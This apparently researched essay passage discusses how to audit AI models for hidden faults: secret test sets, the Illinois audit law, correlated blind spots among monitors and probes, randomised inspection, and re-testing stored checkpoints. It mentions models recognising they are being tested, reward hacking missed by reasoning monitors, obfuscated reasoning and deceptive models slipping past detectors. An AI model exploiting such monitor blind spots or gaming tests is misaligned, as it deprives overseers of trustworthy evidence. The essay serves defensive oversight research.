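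A private test set stops developers from training a model on the exact questions, so the model can't memorize the answers. But a model may still recognize that it is being tested, as GPT-5.2 did with unpublished tests. Private questions are still useful for measuring abilities, because recognizing a test doesn't help a model much with the answers. They are less useful for measuring honesty, because recognizing the test may be enough for a model to pass it.

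A model may learn about an audit method even if nobody at the company tries to beat it. Researchers publish their methods so that others can check and improve them, and developers train new models on enormous amounts of published text. Developers could remove descriptions of audit methods from the training text, as Cam proposes, which would let researchers keep publishing. But a filter would probably miss some descriptions, because the same method may also appear in news stories, discussions and computer code. It is still unclear how much knowing about audit methods changes models' behavior.

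Developers who audit themselves can't keep the method secret from their whole company, but they can keep it from the people who train the model. For example, a separate team could hold the hidden questions and report only a pass or a fail. That team should also record every attempt, since a pass on the twentieth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Good intentions may not be enough to maintain this separation, since Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders.

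Developers might also avoid testing when they expect bad results. Local governments in the United States help run pollution monitors whose readings can lead to penalties against them. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 monitors took fewer measurements on days when the local government had forecast bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. An AI developer could similarly skip a test on the model version most likely to fail it, and the published results would all be accurate.

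### What the Illinois law keeps confidential

Illinois will soon require audits by outsiders. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risks to asking them to show that their processes work.

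The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

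The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. In its report, the auditor must describe its methodology and the kind of information it reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

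The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's freedom of information law will not cover the auditor's working papers, even if the state obtains them.

These rules can keep an audit's details from the public, but not from the developer, which receives the full report and decides what to redact. To prevent selection for hidden faults, an auditor would have to keep the details from the developer, because the developer decides what to train next. The Act doesn't list protecting a test for future use as a reason for redaction. An auditor could still describe a method in general terms and leave the specific test items out of the report.

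For now, this may not matter much. The required audit checks whether the developer complied with the Act, which includes publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor doesn't have to test the models for deception. An auditor who checks records and interviews staff has fewer questions to keep secret, though a developer could still learn which records auditors tend to read.

### What secrecy costs

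If only the auditor knows the method, nobody else can repeat the audit. Knowing how published tests of Android malware detectors worked allowed other researchers to find that the tests had overstated the detectors' accuracy. In Halland, researchers discovered the missing chlamydia cases by using a test that detected a different stretch of DNA. Choosing such a test is much harder for someone who doesn't know what the first one detects.

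Secrecy also makes it harder to appeal an audit result. When faults are rare, most of the models a detector flags may be sound, and a developer whose model was wrongly flagged could do little to contest the result without seeing the evidence. The banks that sued the Fed had a similar complaint, although they also stood to gain from knowing how to pass.

Developers may also become too cautious, like the banks in Leitner and Williams' analysis. If they don't know which answers a secret audit will penalize, they may train models to refuse many harmless requests. Telling developers more about the requirements could reduce that problem without revealing the test questions.

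Some of these problems are avoidable. An auditor can publish old questions after retiring them, so others can look for mistakes. A second auditor can review the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. Developers can appeal to someone who may see the evidence but has no role in training the system. These arrangements take time and money, and they require the public to trust more people, but they seem better than asking everyone to trust a single auditor.

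### Should an audit work even if everyone knows the design?

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak and are slow to replace, but an army can change a key in minutes. Cryptographers still follow this principle, and they publish their designs so that others can find the weaknesses before attackers do.

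An audit's hidden questions and inspection dates are somewhat like the key to a cipher. The auditor can replace them without inventing a new method, and can also choose at random among several published methods. But they become less effective with repeated use, because a developer can learn from a slightly better audit score which of two models came closer to passing. An attacker who guesses the key to a good cipher wrong learns almost nothing about the right one. The auditor therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new questions.

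Publishing an audit method is also a less reliable way to find its flaws than publishing a cipher. Someone who breaks a cipher can prove it by reading a secret message, but someone who suspects that an audit misses deceptive models has to find one and show that it is deceptive, or build one on purpose, as AuditBench did. A published method could go unchallenged for years because it is good or because nobody has a way to check it.

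Even so, it is sensible for auditors to follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that developers know the method. A method that depends on secrecy may fail even if the secret never leaks, because keeping the systems that pass can favor those with faults the method misses. Auditors should therefore choose methods that are easiest to pass by fixing the fault.

The strongest case for an exception is a detector that a developer keeps out of training as a final check. Publishing the finished detector would let anyone train a model against it directly. Its designers can instead publish how they built it and how well it performed, but withhold the weights and the examples they used. Other researchers could then build and test their own version. This protects the detector only if different versions have somewhat different blind spots. Wong and colleagues' results with judges kept out of training suggest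 that this is not guaranteed.

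## Does using several different methods help?

A second audit method helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Adding more methods that miss the same faults does little.

### How much a shared blind spot matters

Suppose three detectors each catch 80% of faults, and their misses are independent. All three then miss the same fault only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. Now suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to all three. If each detector still catches 80% of all faults, it catches 80 of every 90 visible ones and misses 11.1% of them. Together, the three miss

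10% + 90% × 0.111³ = 10.1%

About 99% of the faults that get through are in the blind spot that all three detectors share. If the next batch of models resembled the models that got through, the three detectors together would catch only about 1% of its faults.

A fourth detector with the same accuracy and the same blind spot would barely change the 10.1%. A much worse detector that catches a random 30% of all faults would lower it to 7.1%. The overlap between blind spots therefore matters more than the number of detectors, and can matter more than each detector's accuracy.

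Testing detectors in pairs isn't enough to tell how many faults all of them miss. Three detectors could each miss 20% of faults, and any two could miss the same 4%, as expected if their misses were independent. The share missed by all three could still be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point and measures the effect in 67 language models. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 8%. An auditor who wants to know how much a set of methods misses has to count the known faults that all of them miss.

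Combining detectors also affects the rate of false alarms. The table shows results for three independent detectors, assuming each catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound models.

| The auditor flags a model if | Faults caught | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

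The first rule catches the most faults, but it would wrongly flag about 128 of 900 sound models. In Lo and Zhao's model, that many false alarms limit how harsh a penalty can be before it favors disguise.

### How often do AI monitors fail together?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for monitors that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One monitor was a filter with 174 text patterns, and four were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 560 actions that should be blocked.

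| Pair of monitors | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent monitors:

log(share missed by both) / log(typical share missed by one)

where the typical share is the geometric mean of the two monitors' miss rates. The filter and the judge come out at about 2, and the two judges at about 1.3. The second judge was therefore worth about a third of an independent one.

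A monitor's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other monitors. Extra patterns for cloud services lowered the filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats passing a decision to a human as a miss, but these patterns caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught a few that the judges had missed.

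These results probably overstate the filter's performance, because its makers had used some of the same test cases to improve it. On a separate collection where every monitor missed most cases, the overlap between a filter and a judge was about midway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap. The test cases also didn't change in response to the monitors, so the experiment doesn't show how selection would affect the overlap.

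Judges may fail together because they work alike or because some cases are hard for all of them. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the overlap in their failures, depending on the measure. A judge from another company may not do any better on the hard cases.

Other evidence suggests that language models are becoming more alike in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. This is a reason to doubt that several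 strong models used as judges would make independent mistakes, although getting an exam question wrong isn't the same as missing deception.

Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This matters for developers that use their own models to check each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which AI models with the same origins write software, defend it and test it. A flaw that all the models miss can then get through all three stages.

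Methods for making AI safe in the first place may also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one are all cheap to adopt, but they share almost all their weaknesses. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They conclude that researchers should often favor a method that fails for different reasons than the others, even if it fails more often.

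### Monitors that read different things

One way to reduce the overlap is to give monitors different information. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this with twelve small language models that approved or blocked payments. In each of four model families, one model read each of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. False information in a source could mislead only the models that read that source into approving a fraudulent payment, and it misled them regardless of family.

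Zanolini then compared two ways of combining the verdicts. Requiring approval from readers from at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer. In a worst-case test, however, no rule based on the twelve language models alone could both stop fraud and let correct payments through. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment details made such a rule possible, at least for the attacks in the study.

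An audit of an AI model can draw evidence from its actions, written reasoning, activations and weights. A second monitor that reads the same source as the first can't find evidence that the source doesn't contain. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, researchers replaced a weak monitor of written reasoning with a much stronger one. On one task, the stronger monitor caught no more reward hacking than the weak one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias involved.

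Activations can contain information that the text lacks. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained two models so that both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. The denials were the same, so a reader could only guess which was the lie. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on AI agents that had secretly been given a second task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that used only the agent's actions. These scores don't show how many cases both monitors would miss. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses a more informative design, comparing monitors that use what an observer can see, activations, or both, to measure what the activations add.

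Earlier comparisons of probes and text monitors had mixed results. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a simple probe predicted unsafe answers better than text monitors and human readers, who were often misled by the written reasoning. But in AuditBench, the tools that helped most didn't use the model's internals.

Monitors that read different things can still share a weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes are a useful complement to text classifiers for detecting attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, but that both had trouble with data unlike their training examples. If an auditor trains a probe and a text monitor on the same collection of lies, both might therefore miss a new kind of lie.

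A whole class of probes may also miss some faults. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that research on detecting deception usually assumes an internal conflict between a model's real goals and what it says. A model that sincerely believed its harmful behavior was right might have no such conflict. A behavioral evaluation could be more likely to catch it, since the model might see less reason to hide its behavior.

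### Choosing a method at random

An auditor may not be able to use every method on every model. Suppose there are two methods, the auditor can use only one at a time, and each fault can be detected by only one of them. The first method catches 90% of the faults it can detect, and the second catches 60%.

| How often the auditor uses the first method | Caught, if only the first can see the fault | Caught, if only the second can see it |
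|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 0% |
| Half the time | 45% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 36% | 36% |
| Never | 0% | 60% |

An auditor who always uses the same method catches nothing once every fault is of the kind it misses. To guarantee the highest possible catch rate, the auditor should use the first method with a probability *p* that makes both kinds of fault equally likely to be caught:

0.9 × p = 0.6 × (1 − p)

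which gives p = 0.4. It may seem odd to use the better method less often, but it needs fewer chances to catch the same share of faults. At p = 0.4, the auditor catches 36% of faults whichever way they adapt.

Choosing the method at random also changes what the audit selects for. At p = 0.4, both kinds of fault survive 64% of the time, so neither becomes more common relative to the other. With the first method alone, the kind it can't detect would soon make up nearly all the remaining faults. A fault that both methods miss would still make up a growing share of the remaining faults under either policy.

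The auditor can publish the list of methods and the probability of drawing each one, but has to keep each draw secret until the model is final. A failure also needs consequences, because if the developer could resubmit the same faulty model and the auditor drew again each time, the model would have a 95% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a game between an inspector and someone who may gain by breaking a legal obligation, such as an arms control treaty. The aim is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that makes violations not worth attempting. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on disarmament in the 1960s and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental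 monitoring. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as soon as possible.

Field evidence such as Zou's pollution study is about when inspectors check rather than which method they use. It supports making inspections hard to predict, but it doesn't show how well choosing between methods at random would work.

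Sweden's chlamydia testing was closer to a mixture of methods, although nobody assigned the methods at random. Some counties' tests missed the variant, but other counties' tests still detected it. AI auditors could get a similar benefit if they didn't all adopt the same standard test.

### Testing old samples with new methods

An auditor can also use different methods at different times. Anti-doping agencies do this by storing athletes' samples and testing them again years later. The table gives figures from *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee’s anti-doping policies* for two Olympic Games.

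| Games | Samples tested at the time | Positive at the time | Samples tested again | Positive on the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 54 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |

Counts for Beijing vary, and the German Sport University Cologne lists 65 cases by August 2017. On either count, later tests found about ten times as many violations at both Games as the original tests did.

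The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports that most of the new London cases involved anabolic steroids and were found with a test that didn't exist in 2012. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals because of the re-analysis. The agency chose samples partly by how likely doping was in a given sport or country, so the share that tested positive is a poor estimate of doping among athletes in general.

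Some sports were much worse than others. According to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, later tests of samples from Beijing and London caught 61 weightlifters, 34 of whom had won medals. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* cites a finding that tests of stored samples uncovered 57% of the 134 doping violations that affected medals at the Summer Olympics between 1968 and 2012.

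Later tests worked well because athletes in 2012 couldn't prepare for methods that hadn't been invented yet, and frozen samples don't change. Knowing that samples are stored could also deter athletes, which the International Testing Agency (2022) gives as one reason for the program. The program now also stores samples from the months before each Games. Anti-doping rules currently allow later tests for up to ten years.

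AI developers could store checkpoints and training records in the same way. A saved checkpoint doesn't adapt, so a new method can reveal a fault that earlier audits missed. Testing a series of checkpoints could also show roughly when the fault appeared and which later models might have inherited it.

Parts of this have already been done. OpenAI searched its past training runs for graded reasoning, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested saved versions of o3. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators search the responses models give during training for worrying behavior, test the final checkpoint before release, and keep monitoring the model in use.

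The methods auditors can use later depend on what the developer saves. To apply a new probe to old transcripts, an auditor needs the matching checkpoint to run the text through the model again and recover its activations. A checkpoint with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing a few dozen costs little compared with training the model, though the developer would have to guard them against theft.

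The main drawback is the delay. The Olympic committee can reallocate a medal ten years later, but by then an AI model may already have caused harm or helped train its successors. Stored checkpoints are therefore more useful for correcting the next models than for deciding whether to release the current one. A new method also loses the advantage of being new once developers start choosing models by its results.

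### Does training against one method weaken the others?

Researchers could test this directly by taking models with known faults, such as those in AuditBench, and training them against one audit method. They would then measure how much the faults decreased and how well each of the other methods detected the remaining faults.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary tests with several probes and language-model monitors. Training against a language-model monitor sometimes made a deception probe less accurate, and training against a probe sometimes did the same to a language-model monitor. The paper recommends that developers not rely on a held-out monitor unless they have some reason to think it will stay accurate during training.

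Other studies cover parts of the question. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, three other judges lost almost as much accuracy. These estimates are imprecise, and the loss for the least affected judge could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%. All four judges were language models reading the same answers, so one would expect the most overlap here. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* found that pressure on one kind of text can make another kind less informative, even on tasks the model hadn't trained on. More encouragingly, new probes often still work on models trained against older ones.

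Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests all four methods (behavioral evaluations, written reasoning, probes and weight audits) against each other. It would need a comparison group trained without any audit, because detectors can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the audit, as Wehner and Fritz found with toxicity probes. Ten runs for each method and ten for the comparison group would total 50 training runs, which is practical for a small model.

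They would also need an independent record of which models were faulty, and would have to test every method on the same faults to tell whether the methods had come to miss more of the same ones.

### What it costs to train on a method

Training on a method can make it useless as an independent check. The loss is worthwhile only if training removes enough faults.

Suppose 100 candidate models are faulty, and three independent methods each catch 80% of the faults. If the developer uses all three only to discard models, an average of 0.8 faulty models get through. Now suppose the developer trains on one method, and all the remaining faults evade it. The other two methods miss 4% of what is left, so with *r* as the share of faults that training removes, the number that get through is

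100 × (1 − r) × 4%

This is below 0.8 only if training removes more than 80% of the faults, which is the share the method would have caught in an audit. If training also reduces the other methods' true positive rates from 80% to 60%, together they miss 16% of the remaining faults, and training has to remove more than 95% of the faults to get below 0.8.

Training sometimes removes that many faults, as in Fel and colleagues' experiment. It also leaves the developer with more usable models than discarding does. But the developer has to confirm that the faults are gone, using a check that training hasn't affected.

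The same tradeoff applies to test questions, but developers can replace those more easily. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) suggests describing good behavior through many separate requirements, each with its own examples and a limit on how badly the model may do. Developers would train the model on some requirements and test it on others, to see whether a model that meets the training requirements also meets new ones.

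They measure the gap between the two on a scale where each requirement's score runs from 0 to 1. For their simplest method, the number of new requirements that is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

8 × ln(4 / δ) / ε²

The method uses 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 new examples in total to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the new requirements are a random sample of everything the developer cares about.

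A developer could plausibly write thousands of new test situations, but has only a few kinds of audit method and can't draw new ones at random. So if training has to use up one or the other, it is usually better to use up situations and save at least one method for the final check, preferably one that uses a different source of information.
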